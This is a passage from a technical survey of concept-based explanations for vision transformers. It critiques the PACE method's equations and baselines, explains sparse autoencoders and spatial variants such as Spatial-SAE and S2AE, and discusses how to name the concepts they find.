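| Faithfulness, Flower | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Faithfulness, Cars | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Faithfulness, CUB | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Stability, Color | 0.20 | 0.35 | 1.40 | 4.39 | 1.50 | 4.49 |
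| Stability, Flower | 0.12 | 0.47 | 1.21 | 0.92 | 1.54 | 0.52 |
| Stability, Cars | 0.05 | 0.43 | 1.83 | 1.21 | 1.45 | 1.76 |
| Stability, CUB | 0.05 | 0.48 | 2.53 | 1.55 | 1.80 | 0.64 |
| Sparsity, Color | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Sparsity, Flower | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Sparsity, Cars | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Sparsity, CUB | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

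PACE had the best faithfulness on Flower and CUB, and tied with saliency on Cars and with two methods on Color. Its score of 0.50 on Cars, which has 196 classes, is about a hundred times better than guessing, and PACE used 100 numbers per image instead of 768. But a linear model could not recover the other half of the predictions from the concept shares.

PACE was the most stable method on every dataset. However, the stability test altered images in the same way as the fitting stage, where L_s rewards PACE for ignoring these changes. The result doesn't show how stable PACE would be under other changes, such as fog or a different camera.

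The sparsity scores are less impressive than they look. On Color, about three of the 100 concepts had a non-negligible share in a typical image, which is easy to read. On Flower, about 52 did, which is a long explanation for one photograph. LIME was sparser on both Flower and Cars.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because it has no version of PACE with equal weights.

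### The missing factor in the updates

The model draws each token J × a_j times, but the printed updates use a_j alone. The missing factor of J cancels in the means and covariances, but it changes the assignments substantially.

With 197 tokens, an average patch has an attention weight of 1/197. Suppose its squared distance D is 100 larger for concept B than for concept A. The printed rule then favours A by

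½ × (1/197) × 100 ≈ 0.25

on the log scale, so A is only about 1.3 times as likely as B. With the virtual count of 1, the difference would be 50, and B would be practically impossible. The printed rule could still separate very different concepts. If two centres are three standard deviations apart on all 768 axes, the gap for a token at one of the centres is about 6,900, which gives a log difference of 17.5. But similar concepts, such as two kinds of petal, would blur together.

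The printed rule is also inconsistent, because attention multiplies both the distance and the log-determinant in the objective but only the distance in the update. Suppose concept A has the same centre as B but a spread that is 1% smaller on every axis, and take a typical token from B. In an ordinary Gaussian mixture, A gains 7.7 on the log scale for being narrower and loses 7.8 because the token is further from the centre relative to A's spread, so the two effects almost cancel. Under the printed rule, A still gains 7.7 but loses only 0.04. This makes A more than 2,000 times as likely as B, so narrow concepts would tend to take tokens from wider ones.

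The factor also affects each concept's share of the image. Suppose there are 100 concepts with α_k = 0.01 each, and the patches of one concept receive 80% of the attention. The printed rule gives that concept a share of only (0.01 + 0.8) / 2 ≈ 0.41, because the prior and the attention over the entire image each sum to 1 and so count equally. With virtual counts, its share is (0.01 + 157.6) / 198 ≈ 0.80.

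With the same prior, a concept that is absent from the image would keep a share of 0.005 under the printed rule. That is five times the cutoff for sparsity, so the sparsity score would be zero. If α is the same for all concepts, the printed rule could give the reported scores only if α was below about 0.0011. The alternative is that the code included the factor J. The published equations can't settle which is right, but the code would, and the paper promises to release it.

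### Two consistent versions

Adding J to the printed formulas isn't quite enough, because the model can be read in two ways. In the steps above, each patch has one concept and only its token repeats. The derivatives for this version show that the virtual count multiplies the whole log density in the assignment, but each patch contributes equally to the image's shares. B's share in the worked example would be 0.5, which defeats much of the purpose of using attention as a weight.

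In the other version, each virtual copy of a patch has its own concept. The virtual count then multiplies every term for that patch, so it cancels from the assignment and remains in the shares:

| Version | Weight in the assignment | Weight in the shares | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One concept per patch | J × a_j | 1 | 0.5 |
| One concept per copy | 1 | J × a_j | 0.8 |
| PACE as printed | a_j for the distance, 1 for the determinant | a_j | 0.8 |

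The updates printed in the VALC paper match the second version. They assign each word to concepts by its ordinary distance from them and use virtual counts to compute the shares, means and covariances. This is the better choice for images too, because attention should affect how much a patch counts, not how sure we are of what it contains.

The ordinary distance makes nearly every assignment in 768 dimensions all or nothing, because a gap of 100 changes the log odds by 50. The resulting concept maps look much like those of k-means. Reducing the tokens to fewer dimensions before fitting would soften the assignments, but it might also remove some concepts.

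### The predicted label as an input

The faithfulness score measures how well the concept shares predict the classifier's label. But PACE uses that label, through r_k, to infer the shares for both training and test images. Some of the score could therefore come from the label leaking into the shares.

The size of the leak depends on the size of the weights η. If they lie between −1 and 1, as the proof of the theorem assumes, the label can shift the log odds between two concepts by at most 4/197 ≈ 0.02 at each patch. This is tiny next to the 50 that a distance gap of 100 contributes with virtual counts, but about a twelfth of the 0.25 that the same gap contributes under the printed rule. The missing factor J therefore makes the leak relatively more important. If the weights could grow to 100, the shift could reach 2, enough to change many uncertain assignments.

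Even a small shift could help the logistic regression, because the shift moves all patches in the same direction whenever the classifier predicts a given class, and a linear model can detect a weak signal if it is consistent enough.

The stability test has a similar problem. The printed update for an image includes the concepts of its altered copy, so inference can pull the two explanations together before the test compares them. (The paper prints this term as a dot product, which would add the same amount to every concept and cancel. The derivative of L_s gives a separate value for each concept, which is probably what the researchers intended.)

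Like PACE, saliency and AGI have access to the label, because their gradients depend on which class is predicted. They may have benefited from it too, which makes the ranking of PACE against these two somewhat fairer, but the absolute scores are still hard to interpret.

The leak is easy to fix by setting r_k to zero at inference, computing the shares from the tokens and attention alone, and fitting the logistic regression again. VALC works this way, since its updates never use the label. It scored 89.8%, 99.5% and 100% on the same kind of test with three text collections, so high scores are possible without the leak. However, those collections had only 20, 10 and 5 classes, far fewer than the 100 concepts. PACE's test was harder on Flower, Cars and CUB, where there were at least as many classes as concepts.

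### Whether CRAFT was a fair baseline

CRAFT's faithfulness was at most 0.01 on the three real datasets, about the same as guessing. A hundred random combinations of the token's numbers would probably predict the class better, so the low score suggests a problem with the setup more than a weakness in CRAFT's concepts.

CRAFT builds a separate dictionary for each class, so concept 17 might be a beak in one dictionary and a patch of grass in another. A logistic regression on pooled coefficients requires each concept number to mean the same thing in every image, so it can't use CRAFT's per-class concepts. The numbering may not be reliable even within a class. Akash and colleagues found that in photographs of electric guitars, the leading concept from FACE, a related method, highlighted a different region each time.

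Wang and colleagues acknowledge that CRAFT needs training for every class, but they don't explain how they combined the classes in this test. If they fitted 100 concepts per class, they did so with only about 30 training images per bird species. If they fitted a single dictionary to all classes, they used CRAFT in a way it wasn't designed for. Either way, CRAFT's non-negative factorisation can't reproduce the tokens' negative entries.

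CRAFT does much better in the setting it was built for. Akash and colleagues rebuilt the activations of a convolutional network from CRAFT's concepts and passed them through the original prediction head. The top class stayed the same for 97.6% of images in ImageNet and 94.7% in Places365, a scene dataset. These figures aren't directly comparable with PACE's because the networks and tests differ, but given these results, CRAFT's concepts probably contain some information about the class.

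The rating for multi-level structure is also debatable. PACE gets "full" and CRAFT "partial", on the grounds that CRAFT has no dataset-level explanation. But CRAFT does describe whole classes, though it lacks a set of concepts shared by all of them. Fel shows pages that rank the ten most important CRAFT concepts for a class, each with the image crops that activate it most.

A better baseline would have been k-means or semi-NMF, fitted to the same tokens from all classes with 100 concepts. Both can handle negative entries, and their concepts mean the same thing in every image. An ordinary Gaussian mixture would be even more informative, because if it matched PACE's faithfulness, the attention weights and additional terms would be unnecessary. We can't tell from PACE's advantage over CRAFT which part of its design helps, or whether it would beat a simple shared dictionary.

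### When attention improves the fit

A proof in VALC's appendix divides words into informative words and stop words, such as "the". It shows that concepts fitted with attention weights describe the informative words at least as well as concepts fitted with equal weights, provided attention gives every informative word at least an equal share of the weight and every stop word at most an equal share. This condition is reasonable for text, where Wang and colleagues observed that stop words tend to get less attention.

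For images, the condition would be that attention is higher on patches that matter to the prediction, and the evidence for this is weak. High-norm tokens are a particular risk because one that receives a lot of attention can pull a concept's mean towards itself. Removing them before fitting is therefore more important for PACE than for methods that weight patches equally.

The last layer's attention weights also need to be paired with the tokens that enter that layer, not the ones that leave it. PACE's description suggests that it uses the patch tokens from the end of the network, which a class-token classifier ignores. Using the patch tokens output by the second-to-last layer avoids the mismatch.

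The weights in the formulas can be any non-negative relevance scores, rescaled to add up to one. They can come from attention or, for example, from the absolute values of the gradient-based CDAM scores. A sensible experiment would fit three dictionaries to the same tokens, one each with equal weights, attention weights and CDAM weights, using VALC's version of the updates and leaving the label out. If attention helps, the concepts fitted with it should predict the classifier's output on new images better than those fitted with equal weights.

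## Learning one sparse dictionary for all classes

In PACE, all classes share 100 concepts, and each patch belongs to one of them. A sparse autoencoder also fits a single dictionary to the tokens of all classes, but the dictionary can have tens of thousands of entries. It represents each token as a sum of several entries, so it can describe one patch as yellow, ridged and part of a beak.

### Encoding and rebuilding a token

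A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two steps. The encoder turns a patch token z into a code c, a list of K coefficients with one for each dictionary entry. The decoder rebuilds the token from the code:

c = ReLU((z − b)E + e)

ẑ = cD + b

E is a matrix with 768 rows and K columns, D is the dictionary with one row per concept, and b and e are learned offsets. The ReLU prevents negative coefficients, but the dictionary entries can have either sign, as in semi-NMF. Unlike in semi-NMF, K is usually much larger than 768, and the coefficients come from one matrix multiplication instead of a separate optimisation for each token. This makes encoding fast, though the coefficients may be worse than the best possible ones for that dictionary.

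Reconstruction alone gives training no reason to keep most coefficients at zero. One common remedy is an L1 penalty on the sum of the coefficients:

loss = ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ(c₁ + … + c_K)

The other way is to keep only the k largest coefficients, set the rest to zero, and minimise the reconstruction error without a penalty. This top-k method fixes the number of active entries per token, whereas with L1 the number varies and we have to tune λ to get the average we want.

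Take the token (0.9, 1.1, 2.3), with b = 0 and four dictionary entries:

| Entry | Row of D | Encoder weights | Score | Top 2 | ReLU with e = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | (1, −1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5, 0) | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 1) | (−1, −1, 1) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The top-2 code rebuilds the token as (0.9, 1.1, 2.0), with a squared error of 0.09. An L1 penalty tends to push the offsets e down. If every offset is −0.3, the same two entries stay active, but the rebuilt token is (0.6, 0.8, 1.4) and the error is 0.99. The penalty shrinks the useful coefficients as well as the weak one. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) gives this shrinkage as a reason for using top-k.

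In practice, autoencoders rescale every dictionary row to length one. Otherwise training could lower the L1 penalty by making the rows longer and the coefficients smaller, without making the code sparser. The experiments below also use two variants. BatchTopK keeps the largest coefficients across a batch of tokens, so a busy patch can use more entries than a plain one. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each entry.

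### Why classes can share the entries

A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few of these directions are active in each token, their small overlaps cause little interference. The linear representation hypothesis, in its full form, assumes that there are more concepts than dimensions, that their directions are nearly perpendicular, and that few concepts are active in each token.

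Under these assumptions, one dictionary can cover every class. An entry for teapot spouts has no effect on tokens where its coefficient is zero, so the dictionary can also contain an entry for beaks without mixing the two concepts. With only 100 cluster centres, by contrast, using one for spouts would leave 99 for everything else.

Sharing also makes classes easy to compare. If a classifier averages its final patch tokens and applies a linear head, each token's contribution to class y, up to a constant, is approximately

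w_y · z ≈ Σ_k c_k (w_y · d_k)

where d_k is row k of the dictionary. An entry for wheels thus has one fixed weight for "ambulance" and another for "police van", and we can put the two side by side. In a class-token model, at least one more attention layer separates the patch tokens from the class scores, so the weights aren't fixed and we have to measure the effect of each concept.

### PatchSAE and its concept maps

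In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder called PatchSAE on CLIP's ViT-B/16 image encoder. They trained it with an L1 penalty on the ImageNet training images, using all 197 tokens from layer 11 of 12, where patch tokens can still affect the output. The dictionary has 49,152 entries, 64 for each token dimension.

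To measure how active an entry is in an image, PatchSAE counts the patches where the entry's coefficient exceeds a small threshold. For a class, it adds up these counts over the class's images. In two photographs of hens in different surroundings, one entry's concept map covered the bird in both, while entries for "yellow" and "net" were active in only one photograph. Another entry responded to the printed word "MILK".

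Lim and colleagues also measured how widely each entry is shared between classes. If p_y is the fraction of an entry's total activation that comes from class y, its label entropy is

H = −Σ_y p_y log p_y

An entry's entropy is zero when all its activation comes from one class. Among the entries that were often and strongly active, those with low entropy tended to represent a specific class and those with high entropy a shared style. Many of the entries that were active rarely, weakly and across many classes had no recognisable meaning, so the dictionary contains fewer usable concepts than its 49,152 entries.

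The entries carry information that CLIP uses to classify images. When Lim and colleagues replaced the layer-11 tokens with their rebuilt versions, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.25% to 64.82%. With every entry switched off, it was 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. Switching off the entries most often active for each class lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of random entries. Random entries are an easy comparison, because most of the 49,152 are already at zero in any one image. Entries that are often active across the whole dataset are a fairer comparison, and switching those off also had little effect until many were removed.

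### What changes when CLIP adapts to a task

Lim and colleagues then used the dictionary to study MaPLe, a method that adapts CLIP to a new task by adding a few learned tokens to the input and the first few layers. CLIP's own weights stay fixed, so the same dictionary can describe the model before and after. For each class, they counted the entries that were highly active in both versions, only before adaptation, or only after it. These are some of the averages, for the classes that MaPLe trained on:

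| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Active in both | Only before | Only after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 69.9% | 73.8% | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Aircraft models | 21.7% | 31.2% | 10.10 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Flowers | 56.3% | 88.1% | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Textures | 53.1% | 75.2% | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 |
| Satellite images | 42.6% | 73.1% | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 |

On the flower dataset, accuracy rose by 32 points while the most active concepts stayed almost the same. The researchers conclude that adaptation mainly changes which classes the existing concepts count towards. The satellite images, which differ most from CLIP's usual photographs, were the clear exception among the 11 datasets.

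Accuracy on classes left out of MaPLe's training fell from 62.4% to 55.8% for satellite images and from 66.5% to 60.6% for car models, as one might expect if the new connections were specific to the training classes.

The finding may not extend to other kinds of adaptation. MaPLe can't change CLIP's weights, which limits how far it can alter the concepts. Ordinary fine-tuning can change a model's weights, and Dorszewski and colleagues found more neurons for colours and textures after fine-tuning vision transformers on images of blood cells. The dictionary also came from the original CLIP, so it might have no entry for a pattern that exists only after adaptation, and the pattern would then be missing from the counts.

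### Which concepts different tasks use

In a larger study, *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted a dictionary of 32,000 entries to DINOv2's tokens from 1.4 million ImageNet images, with an average of eight active entries per token. To make the dictionary more stable, they required every entry to be a weighted average of 128,000 k-means centres, a constraint similar to that of convex NMF. The dictionary explained over 88% of the variance.

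DINOv2 has no classes of its own, so they trained linear models on its tokens for three tasks: classifying images, outlining objects and estimating depth. They ranked the entries for each task by

importance of entry k = (average of c_k) × (w · d_k)

where w holds the linear model's weights for one output. Classification drew on more of the dictionary than outlining did, and outlining on more than depth estimation. This may say more about the number of outputs than about the tasks, since a model with 1,000 classes has many more sets of weights to spread over the entries.

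The 50 most important entries for outlining objects all followed edges, such as limbs, rooflines and the spines of sea urchins. The entries for depth fell into three broad groups, which responded to converging perspective lines, soft shadows, and changes between sharp and smooth texture. Fel, Wang and colleagues found these groups by altering images to remove one cue and keep another, for example by blurring away shadows, and recording which entries changed. Some entries responded to several cues.

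For several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three dictionary entries most important for classification was active almost everywhere except on the animal. The entry became inactive when the researchers removed the animal from the picture, so it wasn't a background detector. They call these entries "Elsewhere" concepts and interpret them as a learned negation, meaning that the object is in the image but not at this patch.

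A simpler explanation is that information about the object has spread into the background tokens, as it had in Swin and MaxViT. That would explain the activity in the background but not the gap on the animal. The limit of about eight active entries might explain the gap, if entries for ears, fur and eyes already fill that limit on the animal's patches. Whichever explanation is right, someone looking at the concept map would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on the grass.

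The dictionary also covered the class token and the four registers of this version of DINOv2. Hundreds of entries were active only on registers, and those the researchers inspected responded to properties of the whole picture, such as motion blur, lighting and lens distortion. Only one entry was specific to the class token. Three entries were active across the whole dataset and marked whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. Every patch has a position, so a sparse code is a poor way to describe it.

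### Concepts as regions instead of directions

Fel, Wang and colleagues found reasons in the same dictionary to doubt that concepts are nearly perpendicular directions. Its entries were more similar to each other than random vectors would be, and some pairs, such as those for white and black shirts, pointed in almost opposite directions. The tokens of a single image also lay on a smooth, low-dimensional surface, even after the researchers removed the components that encode position.

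They propose that a token is a sum of several mixtures. One mixture might place it among animals, another among colours and a third among textures. Each mixture combines a few typical points, which they call archetypes:

z = Σ_i Σ_j a_ij p_ij, with a_ij ≥ 0 and Σ_j a_ij = 1 for each active group i

Here p_ij is archetype j in group i. A token could be 0.8 "rabbit" and 0.2 "fox" in the animal group, plus 0.7 "brown" and 0.3 "white" in the colour group. If concepts are directions, we can always add more "rabbit" to a token, but if they are regions, the weight can't go above 1, and pushing the token further would take it outside what the model normally produces. The region view is called the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, after the Minkowski sum, which adds every point of one shape to every point of another.

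Their theoretical argument starts from attention. A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, so it lies inside the shape whose corners are those vectors. The sum of the heads' outputs therefore lies inside the Minkowski sum of these shapes. This is correct, but the corners are the values of the patches in one image, not fixed archetypes such as "rabbit". The argument also covers only what attention adds to a token, but the token also includes the output of every earlier step.

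The researchers call their experimental results "compatible evidence, not proof". Straight lines between two tokens soon left the region where real tokens lie, while paths through neighbouring tokens stayed inside it. Mixtures of only ten archetypes per image also rebuilt the tokens at least as well as the sparse autoencoder, but those archetypes came from the image being rebuilt, whereas the autoencoder used one dictionary for all images.

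If the hypothesis holds, we can't recover the groups from one layer's tokens alone. For example, a regular hexagon is the Minkowski sum of two triangles, but also of three line segments, and we can't tell from the hexagon which set produced it. Fel, Wang and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to settle such cases. Until someone does, a sparse dictionary is a useful approximation, though a very large coefficient doesn't necessarily mean a very clear example of a concept.

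### Why concept maps break into pieces

Concept maps from sparse autoencoders often have holes. One grass entry covers half the lawn, a second covers the rest, and a few patches belong to neither. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, trace this partly to the loss, which is a sum over patches:

loss = Σ_j [‖z_j − ẑ_j‖² + λ‖c_j‖₁]

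The loss is a sum over patches, so it doesn't change if we shuffle an image's patches along with their codes. For example, a solid lawn has the same loss as the same patches scattered at random. The loss treats the concepts at neighbouring patches as independent, but they aren't. In DINOv2, a patch's true neighbours predicted its token better than the same number of random patches from the same image.

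The maps aren't always fragmented, because neighbouring tokens are often similar and so get similar codes, as in the hen photographs. But when two entries fit a patch about equally well, the loss doesn't favour the one that its neighbours use. Mencattini and colleagues point to a second cause of fragmentation. With a fixed number of active entries, an entry that combines pieces of several concepts can rebuild tokens better than an entry for one whole concept.

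### Spatial-SAE: a smooth part and a local part

Their remedy, Spatial-SAE, gives each patch two codes, a smooth code s and a local code r, and rebuilds the token from both. It adds this penalty to the loss, where the sums marked i~j run over pairs of neighbouring patches:

(μ/2) [Σ_i~j ‖s_i − s_j‖² + κ Σ_i ‖r_i‖² − Σ_i~j ‖r_i − r_j‖²]

The first term penalizes changes in the smooth code between neighbours. The last term rewards such changes in the local code, and the middle term stops the total from falling without limit. The constant κ depends only on the layout of the patches.

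For example, a row of four patches might show a wall, with a thin pole at the second patch. For this layout, κ ≈ 3.41. Before multiplying by μ/2, an entry active at strength 1 on all four patches has a penalty of 0 in the smooth code and 4κ ≈ 13.66 in the local code. An entry active at strength 1 only at the pole has a penalty of 2 in the smooth code and κ − 2 ≈ 1.41 in the local code. The wall therefore goes into the smooth code and the pole into the local code.

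The encoder estimates a patch's smooth code by applying attention to its 12 nearest neighbours, excluding the patch itself. It then subtracts the smooth code's reconstruction from the patch embedding and encodes the remainder as a local code. In the top-k version for DINOv2, each patch activates 14 smooth and two local entries from a dictionary of 3,072.

Mencattini and colleagues first built artificial tokens from 256 known concepts, using 60 spatial patterns with five random starts each. Spatial-SAE recovered the concepts better than a standard autoencoder in 288 of the 300 settings. This figure appears to be an average over four sparsity rules. Spatial-SAE did better in all settings that used top-k or BatchTopK, about 99% of those with JumpReLU, and 86% of those with ordinary ReLU and an L1 penalty.

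The comparison favoured Spatial-SAE because it was given the smooth and local parts of the data separately, while the standard autoencoder was given only their sum. In another 159 configurations with top-k, this advantage alone beat the standard autoencoder at least 98% of the time. Adding the spatial penalty improved results further in 91% to 96% of configurations at its lowest strength, and in 64% to 79% at its highest. The penalty therefore helps, but the count of 288 also depends heavily on having the two parts separately, which nobody has for real images.

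**Real images.** For DINOv2, the encoder had to separate the two parts by itself. The researchers scored how well the best single entry matched each annotated object or region, as a percentage of the score of a linear classifier trained for the purpose. These are the results with top-k on a collection of labelled scenes:

| Autoencoder | Active entries per patch | Variance explained | Match with annotations |
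|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| Standard | 16 | 70.4% | 57.5% |
| Spatial-SAE | 16 | 52.4% | 65.4% |
| Spatial-SAE | 64 | 61.1% | 61.0% |

With 16 active entries, Spatial-SAE matched the annotations 8 points better than the standard version but explained 18 points less of the variance. Mencattini and colleagues describe this loss as modest and show that it is concentrated in fine detail. But Spatial-SAE needs 64 active entries to reconstruct tokens as well as the standard version does with eight, and at 64 its lead in matching the annotations falls to 3 points.

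The separate local code still helps. A version that smoothed the whole code, with no local part, scored 6 points lower on matching the annotations at the same penalty strength. The penalty strength also has to be chosen carefully, since 100 times the chosen value ruined the dictionary.

For a classifier, Spatial-SAE gives maps that are easier to read, but the standard version is safer for putting rebuilt tokens back into the model. A token that has lost half its variance may lead to a different prediction, and the paper doesn't test predictions.

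### S2AE: regions from attention

Spatial-SAE uses the same neighbours for every image, wherever the objects are. S2AE, the method of Liao and colleagues, first divides each image into 20 regions by merging the nearest patches step by step. The distance between two patches is small if they are close together in the image and attend strongly to each other on average across all layers.

Two penalties then act on the regions. For entry k and region g, let n_gk be the square root of the sum of the entry's squared coefficients over the region's patches. Leaving out constant factors, the penalties are

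exclusive = Σ_k (Σ_g n_gk)²

group = Σ_g Σ_k n_gk

Suppose an entry has a coefficient of 1 at four patches. If the patches are all in one region, n is √4 = 2 and the exclusive penalty is 2² = 4. If they are in four different regions, the penalty is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = 16, so it is lower for entries that stay in one region. The group penalty is lower when patches in the same region share entries. It is 2 if four patches all use the same entry and 4 if each uses a different one.

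Liao and colleagues tested S2AE on Qwen2.5-VL, a model that gives text answers to questions about images. In layer 15, the average overlap between an entry's active patches and its best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594. Some improvement was almost certain, because the training penalty uses the same kind of regions as this score. The code still explained over 99% of the variance, with about 180 to 215 active entries per token instead of 256.

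A more independent score used another model, SigLIP 2, to measure the similarity of the image areas that activate an entry. In layer 15, it rose from 0.492 to 0.518 for entries that respond to both images and text, but fell from 0.479 to 0.441 for entries that respond only to images. The image-only entries also grew from 27% to 58% of the interpretable entries, so the average over both kinds fell slightly, from about 0.49 to 0.47. This average rose in layer 5 and fell slightly in layers 10 and 20.

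The exclusive penalty may also be too strict. A photograph can contain two birds in separate regions, and an entry for "bird" should be active in both. In a test of the two penalties, the exclusive one alone cut the agreement between patches of the same region from 0.199 to 0.080. Adding the group penalty raised it to 0.153, so patches within a region still share fewer entries than in the standard autoencoder, although S2AE's maps fit the regions better overall.

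Both methods are recent, and nobody has compared them on the same model. Spatial-SAE has better evidence for image encoders because it was scored against outlines drawn by people. S2AE keeps far more of the token. Its regions can also follow an object's shape, but only if attention groups the patches sensibly.

### Dead, merged and unstable entries

**Dead entries.** An entry whose coefficient is zero for every token doesn't affect the reconstruction error, so training doesn't correct it. Liao and colleagues add a loss for rebuilding tokens from entries that have never been active. Mencattini and colleagues instead raise the scores of entries that are inactive in the current batch, and fewer than 0.4% of entries were unused in their main runs. A revived entry can still be meaningless, so a low share of dead entries is weak evidence of how many concepts the dictionary contains.

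**Merged and split concepts.** A sparsity penalty can favour merging concepts that occur together. Suppose "dog" and "pug" are perpendicular directions of length one, and a token is their sum. With two separate entries, the coefficients add up to 2. With one entry of length one that points halfway between them, a single coefficient of 1.41 rebuilds the token exactly. An L1 penalty therefore favours the merged entry, which leaves the "dog" entry inactive on pugs and its concept map blank there, even though pugs are dogs.

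Other entries cover largely unrelated things. Liao and colleagues show an entry for a park bench that was also active on grass, and one for a hat that also covered a black suit. Looking only at the strongest examples can hide this, so it helps to inspect some patches with moderate coefficients too.

As with factorisation, two runs on the same tokens from different random starts can produce different dictionaries with nearly the same error. For example, one may have a single entry for dogs while the other has a separate entry for each breed. Restricting entries to averages of real tokens reduces the number of possible dictionaries but still doesn't guarantee a unique one.

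The standard top-k autoencoder's match with annotations varied by only about one point over five runs, but dictionaries with different entries can score equally well. If an explanation depends on an entry that has no close match in a refitted dictionary, the concept may be an artifact of the fit.

### Computing cost

A small dictionary is quick to fit. Mencattini and colleagues fitted dictionaries of 3,072 entries to about 118,000 photographs on one A100 graphics card. This took six to eight minutes for a standard autoencoder and 28 to 35 minutes for Spatial-SAE, not counting the time to run the images through the frozen model to get the tokens.

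The storage needed for tokens grows quickly with the number of images. The 1.4 million images in the DINOv2 study have 261 tokens each, or about 365 million in total. Storing them at two bytes per number would take roughly 560 gigabytes. The alternative is to recompute them in every pass through the data, and the study made 50 passes.

The autoencoder can be nearly as large as the classifier. PatchSAE's encoder and dictionary have 2 × 768 × 49,152 ≈ 75 million parameters, compared with about 86 million in ViT-B/16. Encoding one token takes about 38 million multiplications, a little under half of what the classifier's layers need per token, not counting the comparisons between tokens in attention. This amount of computation is practical for explaining single images.

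At one minute per entry, a person would need more than 500 hours to look through a dictionary of 32,000 concepts, so large dictionaries depend on automatic naming.

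## Giving the concepts names

A fitted dictionary identifies its concepts only by number. Entry 4,017 may be active on beaks, but a person or another model has to name it "beak". The name doesn't change the concept or the classifier, but it affects what readers believe about the classifier, so a wrong name can do more harm than leaving the entry unnamed.

### Naming from example patches

To name a concept, researchers usually show a person the patches nearest its centre, or those with the largest coefficients, and ask what the patches have in common. A 16-by-16-pixel patch is hard to recognise alone, so the person usually sees the whole photograph with the concept map drawn over it.

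Real photographs are a sensible choice of example. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict the activations of a convolutional network. People were right 73% of the time after seeing one photograph that strongly activated the relevant part of the network, and 65% of the time after seeing one synthetic image optimised to activate it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

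The images that activate a unit most strongly can still be unrepresentative of what it responds to. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which named the neurons of convolutional networks, compared its names with images sampled from three ranges. The names fitted the top 0.1% of activating images well, but many images in the top 1% and 5% showed quite different things. Names for colours still fitted better than names for objects. This is partly unavoidable, because if only one photograph in a thousand contains a beak, most of the top 1% must be photographs without one. A name can therefore be right for strong activations and wrong for weak ones, so an explanation that relies on a weak activation needs its own check. Someone could also tamper with a network to make the top images misleading, and *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) describes how to build one in which they don't match what a unit normally responds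 to.

### Context that leaks into the name

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) gives the example of a neuron that is active on grass near animals but not on other grass. Someone who sees only the active patches will call it "grass", and someone who sees the whole photographs may call it "animal". Both names are wrong. Vision transformers make such cases more likely, because attention can carry information about the animal into the grass tokens.

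In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) measured this leak. They fitted sparse autoencoders to the image encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3, two models that answer questions about images, and had each model name each dictionary entry from the five photographs that activated it most. They also had the model name every entry without photographs. For this, they gave it a blank white image, which has no context to leak, added the entry's dictionary vector at every patch, and asked what the image showed.

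The researchers then examined the 300 entries where the two kinds of name differed most in how well they matched the active region. In one case, the photographs led to "bird perched on a branch", while the blank image led to a description of dense branches with berries. When the photographs had a heat map drawn over them, 41.7% of the InternVL3 entries changed from background to animal in this way. The paper gives 47.7% for Gemma 3, although its count of 125 entries would also be 41.7%. When the researchers hid all inactive patches, the figures fell to 6.3% and 7.7%. The rate across a whole dictionary is probably much lower, since they selected these entries for disagreement.

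Hiding the surroundings makes the names worse. To score a name, Ferrando and colleagues generated pictures from it and calculated how often such a picture activated the entry more than a random photograph did. For Gemma 3, the rate was 79% for names from heat maps, 72% for names from masked photographs and 68% for names from the blank image. Combining photographs with the added vector worked best, at 84% with heat maps, but this requires an image encoder attached to a language model, which an ordinary classifier doesn't have.

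Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) also argue that blacking out inactive patches removes too much, in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*. They kept the masks but added the question and answer that came with each photograph in their dataset. CLIP then ranked the chosen name first in 45% of cases, compared with 15% for an earlier method that used masks alone. But the new method named about 600 visual or mixed entries, while the earlier one named 1,391, so the new method may have left out entries that are harder to name. The added text can also describe things outside the active patches, which would reintroduce the leak.

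Given these results, it makes sense to show each example twice, once whole and once with the inactive patches blurred. If no name fits both versions, the concept should keep its number.

When a concept's name is too broad, comparing the concept with a similar one can help. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) clustered the activations of ViT-B/16 at four depths, which gave each image a sequence of four cluster numbers. They showed a language model grids of images whose sequences differed at only one depth and asked it to name the difference. For the first block, it suggested "cool blue hues" for one cluster and "warm red-orange tones" for another. Some of its other labels were still broad or overlapping. The same method would work for patches, by showing a concept beside its nearest neighbour in the dictionary.

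### CFM: matching concepts to words

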